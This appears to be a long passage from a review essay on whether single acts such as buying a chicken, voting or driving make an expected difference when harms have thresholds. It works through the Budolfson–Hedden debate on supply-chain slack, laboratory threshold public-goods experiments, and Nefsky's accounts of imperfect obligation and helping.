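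Budolfson is right about the T-shirts, because even after allowing for mistakes, the expected effect is 0.00125 of a shirt, 1/800 of Kagan's figure. Even a customer who ignored the sales history and thought every total up to 40,000 equally likely would calculate an expected effect of only an eighth of a shirt. If Richard added another 5,000 shirts for every 5,000 sales above 18,000, there would be five thresholds in that range, and her estimate would rise to 0.625.

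Michaelson gives a milder example, in which the expected effect of buying a chicken is less than one chicken, but not by as much as intuition suggests. A butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 23, and the number that other people buy each day follows the roll of two twelve-sided dice. Three of the 144 equally likely rolls add up to 22, so one more purchase has a 1 in 48 chance of triggering an order, and its expected effect is 25/48, or about half a chicken. Michaelson, however, calls days when one more purchase would trigger an order "exceedingly rare", and says that the expected harm of buying a chicken is far less than that of killing one.

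### Dog food, grazing permits and light switches

Budolfson thinks the meat industry is more like Richard's basement than it seems. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, or to renderers who turn it into animal feed, much as Richard sells shirts to his neighbour. He thinks the size of this slack matters less than its reliability. He argues that if there is sure to be some slack at every stage between the shop and the farm, the chance that one purchase makes a difference quickly becomes "nearly infinitesimal". He compares it to the chance of casting the decisive vote when one candidate has a reliable lead.

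Budolfson also argues that a small change that does reach the farms has little effect there. American ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and accept whatever profit they make at the feedlot. When conditions get worse, many of them feed the herd less or even send it to slaughter early. Ranchers who lease government land need grazing permits, which are scarce, and keeping a permit usually makes sense only for a rancher who grazes as many cattle as it allows. So even if one person's purchase raised the price at a feedlot by a cent, the number of cattle would barely change. He expects the same of chicken farming, where profits depend mostly on the cost of feed and fuel.

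Budolfson also tests Norcross's reasoning by rewriting his passage about chickens to be about electricity. In the new version, 250,000 customers each use 25 units of power a year, and the industry cuts production for every 10,000 who give up power. The same reasoning implies that each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a very large effect. Budolfson finds this absurd. A person who turns off the lights at home changes the local voltage by an amount that no power company can measure, and the change in the meter reading is lost in the insignificant digits of the company's total.

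The electricity example is weaker than the T-shirt case, because rounding creates thresholds that repeat. If the company rounds total use to the nearest 1,000 units, saving one unit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering the rounded total by 1,000, unless somebody can predict total use to within a few hundred units. A grid also stores very little energy. When people use less power, the generators speed up slightly until their controls reduce the supply of fuel or steam. The controls may not respond to tiny changes, but the load on the grid always fluctuates by much more than one household's lights, so nobody turning off a light can know that the controls won't respond.

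### Slack moves thresholds without removing them

Hedden agrees that reasoning alone cannot show that expected and average effects are always equal. He allows that an evil demon could plant misleading evidence that convinces everyone they are far from a threshold, in which case an appeal to expected value would fail. But he thinks Budolfson has misunderstood slack, which helps determine where the thresholds are, usually by moving them further apart, but does not remove them. Kagan had already allowed that thresholds might be far apart and that each purchase would probably change nothing. If slack makes a purchase less likely to trigger an order, it will normally make the order larger too.

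Suppose a wholesaler orders 1,000 birds whenever total sales reach a multiple of 1,000. It then decides to let a reserve of 100 birds run down before it orders, so the thresholds move to 1,100, 2,100 and so on. If a shopper's uncertainty about total sales has a standard deviation of 600, her chance of triggering an order is 1 in 1,000 both before and after the change. If the wholesaler instead waits for 5,000 sales and orders 5,000 birds, her chance should fall to about 1 in 5,000. But this holds for every total she might expect only if her standard deviation is at least about 2,500. If it is smaller, she may be able to tell that the next threshold is far away, as Richard's customers can.

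McMullen and Halteman distinguish slack that a seller uses up before reordering from waste that stays the same whatever people buy. An egg producer who refills a local warehouse only when it is almost empty has the first kind, and the threshold is the size of one shipment. A firm may lose some chickens because a better tracking system would cost more than it saved. It would lose the same number whether sales were high or low, so those losses cannot absorb the effect of an extra purchase.

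Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this second kind of slack with two imaginary grocery chains. Every month, Frugalmart orders as many chickens as it expects to sell the next month. ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell, and the extra birds become rotisserie chicken, dog food or rubbish. ProdigalCo is far more wasteful, but its orders respond to sales just as Frugalmart's do, so buying a chicken there has the same expected effect. If ProdigalCo instead ordered 10% more than it expected to sell, each extra expected sale would add 1.1 chickens to the order, so waste would increase the effect of a purchase.

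### What ranchers do next year

Hedden replies that the point about ranchers concerns only the short term. A rancher may raise the same number of cattle this year whatever the price, but a lower profit leaves less money for next year's herd. Lower profits may also deter someone from entering the business, or lead a struggling rancher to keep sheep for wool instead. Budolfson says that ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford "insofar as" they think cattle are a good investment, and Hedden points out that consumers' purchases can affect whether they think so.

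The T-shirt case leaves out effects of this kind because Richard looks only at the latest month. Suppose he also reviewed his business every five years and set his standard print run at 5,000 more than his average monthly sales, rounded to the nearest hundred. One purchase raises a 60-month average by 1/60 of a shirt, so it has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of changing the rounded figure by 100. The new print run would then apply for 60 months:

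(1/6,000) × 100 × 60 = 1

The purchase would add one shirt in expectation over the following five years, even though it would have almost no chance of affecting next month's printing. This result holds even when the sales history is taken into account. If monthly sales are independent with a standard deviation of 500, their five-year average has a standard deviation of about 65, which is wide enough for the result to hold with thresholds 100 apart.

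Hedden shows that one purchase has some chance of a large long-term effect, but he doesn't estimate how large that chance is. Large increases in demand for chicken are estimated to raise production by about three quarters as much, which supports him at the scale of whole industries. Grazing permits are a better example for Budolfson. If the government fixes the number of cattle on leased land, and ranchers always graze the maximum, demand doesn't affect how many graze there. But this is as true of a million purchases as of one, and the number of cattle on private land can still change with demand.

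Hedden also thinks that a chicken's suffering plausibly outweighs the net pleasure of eating a hundred chickens. If so, buying a chicken would be wrong even if the expected effect were only about 0.01 of a chicken.

### What a shopper knows about slack

Budolfson's claim about reliability combines two kinds of knowledge. Shoppers can be certain that supermarkets throw meat away without having any idea how close a particular supermarket is to changing its order. Hedden argues that a buyer who wants to dismiss the expected effect needs detailed evidence about how the slack works, where it puts the thresholds, and how much other people will buy. Budolfson gives his readers these facts about Richard. Hedden says he doesn't know even roughly how many chickens people eat worldwide each year, and he doubts that even industry experts could roughly locate the thresholds, especially those that affect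 production over many years.

McMullen and Halteman add that these thresholds keep moving. A farmer's profit depends on both costs and prices, so each change in costs also changes the price at which some farmer would raise fewer animals. The many influences besides sales that Budolfson mentions, such as the price of feed and the condition of the land, therefore give shoppers more reason to be unsure where the thresholds are. Waste at a shop might even be a sign that a threshold is close, because the shop may have been ordering too much and be about to cut back.

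The comparison with voting also weakens Budolfson's case. He thinks buyers have more reliable information about slack than voters have about a candidate's lead. But voters know that the threshold is half the votes, and they can use polls to estimate the candidate's total. Hedden therefore thinks that voters in a one-sided race can know their votes are very unlikely to matter, while shoppers usually cannot know this about their purchases.

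Sometimes a shopper could learn that a business has not changed its orders for years. Isaacs and colleagues discuss the philosopher Andrew Chignell's example of the Kantian Chicken Factory. This sandwich chain orders 1,000,000 chickens a month, enough for 20 million sandwiches, as long as monthly sales stay between 19.9 and 20 million. If sales fall below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens, and it cuts the order again for each further drop of 100,000 sandwiches. Sales have stayed in the same band every month for ten years.

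Chignell thinks the example is realistic and that a single purchase in it is very unlikely to matter. But Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, which use one chicken, adds more than 0.08 of a chicken in expectation. They omit the details, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose monthly sales are independent and normally distributed around the middle of the band, and that crossing the upper limit adds 5,000 chickens. If there is a 50% chance of ten years without a change, the standard deviation is about 18,000 sandwiches, and the expected effect of buying 20 of them is about 0.1 of a chicken.

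A long record without a change therefore reduces the expected effect by a factor of about ten. According to Isaacs and colleagues, the effect falls below 0.001 only if a customer is more than 99% sure that sales are between 19.92 and 19.98 million. Richard's customers have information that good, because his records show that sales have stayed at least 2,000 below the threshold. A customer who knew only that he had never changed his print run would know much less.

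### Thresholds that follow sales

The lake example showed that the threshold and the total can be linked so that they stay apart. Hedden notes that Budolfson could reply that the same may be true of a seller like Richard, who may arrange his business so that sales never approach a threshold.

Suppose Richard's thresholds are 5,000 sales apart, and a new customer knows nothing about his business. She thinks total sales are equally likely to be any number in a wide range, and that the thresholds are equally likely to start at any point. If the total and the thresholds are independent, her chance of triggering an extra 5,000 shirts is 1 in 5,000. But perhaps Richard hates changing his print run, so every year he estimates his sales and puts the nearest thresholds 2,500 above and 2,500 below his estimate. If actual sales are always within 1,000 of the estimate, no purchase ever triggers extra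 shirts. Each of her beliefs, taken separately, can still be uniform, but she would be wrong to treat the total and the thresholds as independent, because both are tied to Richard's estimate.

Hedden sees little reason to expect such a link in the global meat market. Its many producers act independently, their number keeps changing, and none of them can set world production or is likely to care much about exact world demand. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone decides where the thresholds fall for the whole market. It is less convincing for a single supermarket, because the supermarket forecasts its own sales and may not want to revise its order every week.

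In a simple model, a supermarket expects to sell 1,000 chickens a week. If sales exceed the forecast by more than 100, it adds 100 chickens to the next order, and if they fall short by more than 100, it cuts the order by 100. Weekly sales have a standard deviation of 32, as they would if customers decided independently. If the forecast is exactly right, one purchase has about a 1 in 5,300 chance of causing an increase or preventing a cut, so on average it adds only about 0.02 of a chicken to the next order. Counting only the next order, Budolfson would be nearly right, even though the supermarket doesn't waste an unusual amount.

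But forecasts go out of date. Suppose the neighbourhood has grown or shrunk since the supermarket's last forecast, and the customer thinks true average sales are equally likely to be anywhere within 100 of that forecast. Averaged over this range, one purchase adds half a chicken to the next order. Most of this effect comes from the possibility that sales have moved close to one of the limits. The effect could be larger over several weeks, because an increase in the order that matches a real change in demand is likely to last. Thresholds that follow sales therefore make a purchase ineffective only while the forecast's error is small compared with the margin around the forecast, and a customer rarely knows whether it is.

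### Facts that could settle the dispute

Apart from changes in stock, every chicken a farm raises is either sold or wasted. One extra purchase must therefore lead to one more chicken raised, one fewer sold to somebody else, one fewer wasted, or some mixture of these. In Richard's basement, the whole effect is on waste, because each extra sale leaves one fewer shirt for the stove. Budolfson's argument works only if something similar is true of the meat industry for longer than a week or two.

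It would therefore help to know how waste changes when a shop's average sales rise. With a fixed delivery, a shop that sells one more chicken this week probably throws away one fewer. If later deliveries rise to match sales, the drop in waste only delays the effect on production. If waste stays lower permanently, slack has absorbed the purchase. McMullen and Halteman expect deliveries to catch up, because a company that keeps selling surplus chicken for dog food would go out of business. They accept that a government could change this by promising to buy farmers' surplus. Such policies used to be common, but governments have largely abandoned them. McMullen and Halteman think the policies mostly delayed the response to consumers.

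Researchers could test the effect of single purchases by buying one extra chicken a week for a year in half of a sample of 10,000 shops. If each purchase had an effect of one chicken, orders from those 5,000 shops would rise by about 5,000 birds a week. If each shop's slack absorbed the extra sale, total orders would not change. If a shop's weekly orders vary independently around a known level with a standard deviation of 30, the researchers could estimate the average effect per purchase with a standard error of about 0.08 of a chicken, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of one from zero. The experiment would cover only the link between customers and shops. For wholesalers and farms, researchers would need records of how orders and flock sizes respond to small changes in sales, and how often companies revise their forecasts.

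On present evidence, Hedden has the better case about chicken. Budolfson shows that the supply chain has slack, but not that this slack keeps sales away from the thresholds or that waste permanently absorbs single purchases. His objection does apply to people with unusually good information.

### Budolfson's later work

In *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, a textbook chapter that went to press in 2020, Budolfson restates the objection more cautiously. He begins with a coffee shop whose managers force their staff to work on Thanksgiving. He argues that one customer's breakfast will not affect whether the shop opens next year, and that a large tip may even leave the staff better off. On meat, he says that whether a single purchase matters is partly an empirical question. He now says only that "it isn't clear" that a one-cent rise in the price of cattle would have an appreciable effect,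 whereas he earlier said the effect would be far too small. But he repeats the points about slack and ranchers, and still concludes that the expected effect of one person's choices is nearly zero. He cites Norcross for the opposing view but does not discuss McMullen and Halteman's evidence, which had appeared in 2018. Hedden's article came out in July 2020, probably too late for Budolfson to consider.

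Budolfson also has a paper on a different question in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, a collection edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024). His 2018 article treated consequentialism as failing by its own standards if everyone could follow it with collectively bad results. In the new paper, he argues that this is sometimes true of every plausible moral theory. In one case, 1,000 people in separate booths each choose A or B. If all choose A, everyone gains 99 units of good, and if all choose B, everyone gains 100. If the choices are mixed, those who chose A gain 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Everyone can see that B is too risky and that the others will see this too. Each person should therefore choose A, although they would all do better if they all chose B. If Budolfson is right, a collectively worse result does not by itself count against consequentialism.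 His argument about this case does not depend on slack or on tiny chances of being pivotal.

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The Hidden Zero Problem*, extend the worry about lost effects to charity. They write the good that an extra dollar does as a product of three factors:

(good per unit of activity) × (activity per dollar of budget) × (budget per dollar donated)

A charity can rank highly on the other factors even when the last one is zero, and then a donation to it does no good. Suppose a rich foundation always tops up a charity's budget to $1 million. A donor who gives $100 reduces the foundation's contribution by $100 and leaves the budget unchanged. The foundation absorbs the donation much as Richard's neighbour absorbs a change in sales, except that the foundation does so by giving less in response.

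## How other people's contributions respond to uncertainty about the threshold

People may adjust their contributions to what they believe about the threshold. For example, villagers may take fewer fish if they think their lake's fish stock is about to collapse. Anyone forecasting the final total has to allow for such changes. Economists and psychologists have tested these responses in laboratory games. Most of the games concern public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay.

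### Five people with one token each

In McBride's model of residents who want a traffic signal, each resident considers only their own interests. If contributing costs a resident c and the signal is worth v to them, contributing is worthwhile when their chance of being pivotal is at least c/v.

Suppose five people each have one token, and the good is worth 6 tokens to each of them, so c/v is 1/6. If everyone knows the threshold is 3, three people can contribute and each is certain to be pivotal, but a fourth would have no chance of being pivotal. If the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, a fourth contributor has a 1/3 chance of being pivotal and should join. If it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, everyone has a 1/5 chance, which is still more than 1/6, so all five should contribute. But if the good is worth only 3 tokens, c/v is 1/3, so a 1/5 chance is too small and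 nobody should contribute.

The same reasoning works for any prior with a single peak. Contributions stop growing at the point beyond the peak where the density falls below c/v. Wider uncertainty lowers the peak and raises the density far from it. When the good is valuable, c/v is low, so people keep contributing into the part of the scale where the density has risen. When the good is worth little, even the new peak may be below c/v, and contributions collapse. (Nobody contributing is often stable too, because a lone contributor may have no chance of success.)

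*Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) tested this on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 sessions of up to 30 rounds. A computer formed new groups of five every round, and nobody could communicate. The table compares the predictions with average contributions from the eighth round on. The last column gives a rough estimate of the chance that one person's token was pivotal, assuming the other four each contributed independently at the average rate.

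| Value of the good to each person | Possible thresholds | Predicted contributions | Actual contributions | Chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 37% |
| 3 tokens | 1 to 5 | 0 | 2.30 | 20% |
| 6 tokens | 3 | 3 | 3.43 | 28% |
| 6 tokens | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3.45 | 25% |
| 6 tokens | 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.56 | 20% |

Average contributions moved in the predicted directions, but much less than predicted. In seven sessions the range of thresholds changed halfway through, and contributions moved in the predicted direction in only four of them. Even when people knew the threshold, not every contributor was pivotal, because groups had no way to agree on who would contribute and often had too many contributors or too few.

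Before each decision, McBride paid the students to predict how many of the other four would contribute, and used their answers to calculate how likely each student thought it was that their token would be pivotal. Only 65% of decisions maximised the student's expected payoff. The share of students who gave rose with this likelihood, from under half when it was far too low to justify the cost to about three quarters when it was far more than high enough. Students also seemed to worry more about giving when the threshold would not be met than about giving when others had already done enough.

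People who count the benefit to the whole group should be more willing to contribute than these predictions suggest. If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the good is worth 3 tokens to each of five people, contributing one token produces an expected 3 tokens for the group (1/5 × 3 × 5), although a selfish player should keep it.

### A dividing line at 15.8 chips

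Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied groups of ten in which each player lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought by anyone in the group earned each player €0.05. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. They then made their real decisions once, after five practice rounds with other people.

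The researchers kept the average threshold at 150 and varied only the range. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, and the others' total is inside it. One more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the player who buys it. An expensive chip costs that player €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so buying it pays only if

15/w ≥ 0.95

or if w is at most about 15.8. With a wider range, selfish players should buy nothing, because no expensive chip is worth its price and the cheap ones cannot reach the range. A player who counted everyone's losses would still buy chips in a range up to 300 wide.

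Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg took part, in ten groups for each range. The table's last column shows the group's expected saving from one more chip. This is the chance of crossing the threshold multiplied by the group's loss of €150, assuming the final totals are normally distributed with the average and spread found in the experiment.

| Threshold | Average final total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Expected saving from one more chip |
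|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 8 of 10 | €7.50 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 148 and 160 | 4 of 10 | €8.90 |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 80 and 139 | 0 of 10 | €0.70 |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 68 and 130 | 0 of 10 | €0.70 |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 0 of 10 | €0.10 |

When players knew the threshold, most of them gave their share of 15 chips or close to it. In a group that ended at exactly 150, removing any one chip would have lost the whole €150, although the average effect was only €1 per chip. In a group that reached 159, no single chip was necessary. Someone who knew only how such groups tend to behave should have expected one more chip to save about €7.50.

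Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 to 20 chips left the average threshold unchanged but reduced the average total by 36 chips. Every group's total then fell below the range, where one more chip could not prevent the loss. The €0.70 in the table comes entirely from the possibility that a new group would give more than any of these ten did.

Players in every version judged the threshold accurately, guessing about 150 on average. Neither their confidence nor their dislike of risk explained how much they gave. But some players lost trust in each other when the threshold was uncertain. Of those who faced the range from 100 to 200, 30% named resignation or distrust as the main reason for their contribution, compared with none of those who knew the threshold.

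In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the same two economists had already run the games with a threshold of 150 and with the widest range. They found that uncertainty about where the threshold was stopped groups from avoiding the loss, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not.

### When the total stays inside the range

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the comparison in a longer game. They put 240 people from the University of Western Australia into groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group gave less than the threshold, each member lost 90% of their remaining money.

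Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole dollar amount from $0 to $240. In two further versions, players started with that range, but an unexpected warning before the sixth round narrowed it to $84–156 or $108–132.

| What the players knew | Average final total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
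| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss also rose, from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, that rise could be due to luck. Even after the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 needed to be safe, a total of $22 per player.

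The groups with the widest range did much better than Barrett and Dannenberg's groups. They also gave far more than the $11 that Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts for selfish players. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found almost the same totals in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, using the game on which this one was based. Repetition may have helped, because players could see what others had actually given before deciding again.

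Contributors in these groups could also affect the chance of a loss, because a range that starts at zero includes every total the group can reach. Wherever the total ends up, another dollar lowers that chance by 1/240. At the average total of $101, the group would lose about $125 if it failed, so the dollar saves about $0.52 in expectation. The same calculation gives about $1.60 after the wide warning and about $4.30 after the narrow one. By contrast, Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range started at 100 chips, and nearly all the totals fell below that. The expected effect of one contribution therefore depends on how likely the final total is to fall inside the range, as well as on how wide the range is.

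Players in all these games knew the probabilities. Dannenberg and colleagues found that uncertainty was most harmful when players did not know them, though early and credible commitments helped. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that other researchers have found no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities.

When harm begins because people take too much, uncertainty about the threshold tends to increase the total taken. Barrett and Dannenberg review games in which players claim shares of a common resource and all get nothing if their claims exceed its size. When the size is very uncertain, players overestimate it and claim more. Villagers who are very unsure how much fishing the lake can sustain may therefore overfish it by so much that one fish is unlikely to determine whether the harm occurs.

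### Forecasting the final total

Someone estimating the effect of their own contribution should use their best evidence to judge how likely the threshold is to lie at a particular place, but should forecast the final total from what the other people believe about the threshold, even if those people are wrong. If one of Barrett and Dannenberg's players had secretly learned that the threshold was 150 while the others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, she should have expected a total near 77 and concluded that her own chips could not prevent the loss.

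She might have done much more by telling the others, if they believed her. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that groups facing a range of 145 to 155 had about a 75% chance of avoiding the loss, while groups facing 140 to 160 had no chance. For a group of ten, that difference is worth about €112 in expectation. An average player in the wider range had only about eight chips left, and adding them would have brought the group's total to about 126, still short of 140.

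In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) let players choose whether to learn an uncertain threshold. Groups supplied the public good 12 percentage points more often when players had this choice, and another 11 points when players could also see whether others had chosen to learn the threshold.

Pledges predict total contributions well only when people have reason to keep them. When the threshold was known, groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment pledged an average of 147 chips and gave 151. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they pledged 158 and gave 77. Anyone who believed the pledges in the second case would have expected one more chip to save the group €1.50, more than ten times the estimate based on actual contributions.

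A forecast of other people's contributions should sometimes have two peaks. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) modelled groups of eight in a population whose members copy successful behaviour. Contributing costs a tenth of a person's money, and a group that misses the threshold loses everything with probability r. With a uniform prior over thresholds from 0 to 8, each person has a 1/9 chance of being pivotal whatever the others do. Contributing then pays only if r/9 is more than 0.1, so cooperation spreads when r is above 0.9 and dies out when it is below. If most of the probability is on middle or high thresholds, cooperation can settle at either a low or a high level, depending on where it starts. A forecaster who averaged those two levels might predict a total that almost never occurs.

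### What small games leave out

The experiments are better evidence of the direction of people's responses than of their size. In two games where the range of possible thresholds had the same average as the known threshold, the chances of success were about 0% and 42%, because the games had different rules and their ranges started at different points. The experiments don't show how far short of a real threshold a country or an industry would stop.

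The players also risked only a few dollars or euros, most of which the researchers had just given them. They might be more careful if they faced a real catastrophe, or try harder to get others to contribute. These players protected only themselves and their own group, whereas the victims in Kagan's cases are often chickens or strangers. Members of a group of ten can also notice when one of them gives nothing, but a single shopper among millions has no such influence on the others. Even the largest of these games is therefore weak evidence of how a whole market or electorate would respond to news about a threshold.

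The researchers also told everyone the same range and set the threshold by random draw. Outside such experiments, people disagree about whether a threshold exists, and some profit from the dispute. People can also pass laws that punish those who do not contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Where such rules already determine how much people contribute, uncertainty about the threshold may have little effect on the total contributed.

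## Deciding whether to contribute when the chance is very small

An expected effect far below the average does not by itself tell anyone what to do. On the plain expected-value view, a person compares it with the cost of acting. A contribution is worth making if

H × P > c

where H is the benefit of reaching the threshold (or the harm of crossing it, if the contribution consists in holding back), P is the chance of being pivotal, and c is the cost, including whatever else the same time or money could have achieved. If evidence of slack lowers P by a factor of 100, the most that anyone should pay to contribute also falls by a factor of 100, but it does not fall to zero.

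Whether a very small chance of deciding an election justifies voting depends partly on how much time and effort voting takes. Sam Fullhart, in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, cites an optimistic estimate that a voter in an American swing state has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate is worth $33 billion to the public, as in Brennan's example, the expected benefit of that vote is $3,300. If the chance in a very safe state is 1 in 10 billion, the expected benefit is $3.30. That would justify dropping a completed ballot into a mailbox on the way home, but not missing two hours of work.

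Sometimes P is close to zero because other people would make up for whatever one person does. Venkatesh discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, another scientist will certainly take the job and do equivalent research, so refusing achieves nothing. Carbon emissions can work similarly under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy permits to emit. If one household uses less carbon, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms can buy and use the rest. The economist and philosopher John Broome has estimated that one drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm, but Venkatesh argues that the true figure is lower because of this kind of replacement. Judged by expected value, it may then be permissible for each person to go on driving, even if everyone would be better off with all of them cutting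 back.

### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky (2021) argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that the expected-value view demands either too little or too much. She compares two imaginary people. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend, drives her SUV to a grocery store just down the street, and takes it out for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and mostly walks, cycles and takes public transport. She occasionally drives an old car to the woods to go hiking, and two years ago she flew to Italy.

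Nefsky stipulates that one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips to the woods produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure, so the two outings have the same expected value. If the harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong, however often she drives. If the harm does outweigh the pleasure, Green also acts wrongly on her rare trip. Nefsky finds both results hard to believe.

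Nefsky supports the first possibility with an unpublished argument by Budolfson. If a drive takes emissions past a threshold, somebody else's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later, so the drive makes no real difference. Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, and that even a tiny change in timing might alter where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it. She accepts only one small chance that the drive makes things worse, since global emissions might peak exactly at a threshold.

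This leaves out the harm of an earlier start. Suppose the world is certain to cross a threshold, and that crossing it starts damage of $1 trillion a year that continues indefinitely. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a drive that emits 20 kilograms brings the crossing forward by about 16 millionths of a second. That adds about 50 cents of damage, half of Broome's estimate. Nobody could notice so little extra drought, but a million of these drives would add 16 seconds of it and $500,000 of damage, so, as with Hedden's thousand switches, it cannot be true that every drive adds nothing.

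At these prices, Lavish's drive is permissible if her enjoyment is worth more than the expected harm. If this seems too lenient, the better objection is to the prices, since a dollar lost by a hungry farmer matters more than a dollar's worth of fun for Lavish. Her small chance of causing harm is not the reason for the leniency, because a million drives that each did $1 of harm and gave $10 of enjoyment would together be permissible by the same calculation.

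Defenders of expected value might reply to the other half of the dilemma that Lavish is still much worse than Green because she does the same wrong far more often, but Nefsky thinks Green does no wrong at all. They might also say that a rare trip gives more pleasure than a weekly one, but Nefsky points out that a familiar route can become more enjoyable. In any case, Nefsky thinks Green is allowed to drive even if a two-hour bus would take her to the same trail. Assessing a whole year's driving at once doesn't change the comparison, because fifty drives have about 50 times the chance of causing harm and bring 50 times the pleasure.

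Nefsky proposes an *imperfect obligation*, a duty to avoid collectively harmful acts often enough, but not every time. Lavish violates it by emitting too much over the years, but Green can take her trip without violating it. Likewise, someone who generally buys fair trade coffee may occasionally buy an ordinary cup. Nefsky allows that factory-farmed meat may call for a stricter rule, though she suspects that buying it seems worse partly because buyers do not feel how unlikely one purchase is to matter.

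Nefsky leaves open how much is enough, but a person deciding what to do needs some answer. One answer is to keep cutting emissions until even the easiest remaining cut would burden them more than the harm it prevents would burden others. Lavish, who could easily walk to the store, then has many cuts to make, while Green has already made most of hers. Expected value can therefore explain most of the difference between their lives. It can't distinguish between the two drives that Nefsky made identical, because whether Green has already done her share doesn't change the effects of her next drive.

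Nye and colleagues deal with those drives by separating how strong a reason is from whether an act is wrong. They cite Norcross's view that calling an act wrong depends partly on whether blame or guilt would be appropriate. Green may then have as much reason as Lavish to stay at home without deserving blame for going. This seems reasonable. If Nefsky is right about the two women, people need a further theory of obligation, but they don't need to change their estimates of what each drive does.

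### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky also rejects the assumption that an act can be useful only if it might be pivotal. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she observes that people sometimes think of a vote as real progress toward electing a candidate without believing that it will make a difference. Her 2017 article *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* turns this thought into a theory. In the summary that Asker (2023) gives in *The problem of collective impact*, an act of some type can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, two things are possible:

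1. The outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people do acts of that type.
2. The outcome will occur at least partly because enough people do them.

An act can be part of the cause of an outcome without helping in this sense. *What Is the Point of Helping?* (Fanciullo, 2020) repeats Nefsky's example of a driver who adds money to a parking meter that already runs until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. The police later see a time past six on the meter and do not ticket her. Her coins are part of the reason the meter shows that time, but they do not help, because she was never at risk of a ticket for an expired meter.

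In Parfit's case of the thirsty people in the desert, Nefsky argues that pouring in a pint of water could help as long as it is still open whether enough others will pour in theirs. The pint actually helps only if the suffering is then relieved, but the possibility of helping gives a reason to pour it in. That reason does not depend on finding a threshold, which matters to Nefsky because she had earlier questioned whether every collective harm has one. She suggests that the reason is stronger if the outcome is more important, if the act makes a larger causal contribution, and if the chance of success is closer to 50–50.

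Nefsky argues that a reason to contribute must concern the outcome. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she considers the suggestion that people should contribute to take part in a good project or to express concern. Somebody who wanted only to express concern for the thirsty could hold up a banner and keep the water. In another of her examples, three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One walker has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and the third has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, with or without the quarter. The third walker would be taking part in the purchase by adding the quarter, but has little or no reason to add it.

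On Nefsky's theory, an act with a tiny chance of deciding an outcome can have a much larger chance of helping to bring it about. Nye and colleagues give the example of a voter who has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election, where the better candidate has a 50% chance of winning. On this theory, a vote for that candidate has a 50% chance of helping them win. But it would be one of tens of millions of votes that helped, so its causal contribution would be very small.

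Asker argues that the theory therefore has the same weakness that Nefsky finds in expected value. New laws or technology may do more than shoppers to reduce animal suffering, and too few shoppers may give up meat in time. A shopper's reason to give up meat then rests on a small chance of making a small contribution, and the pleasure of a meal might easily outweigh that reason. Nefsky could reply that any real progress gives a strong reason, however small the contribution. As far as Asker can see, any ground for saying this about helping would equally support saying it about a small chance of being pivotal.

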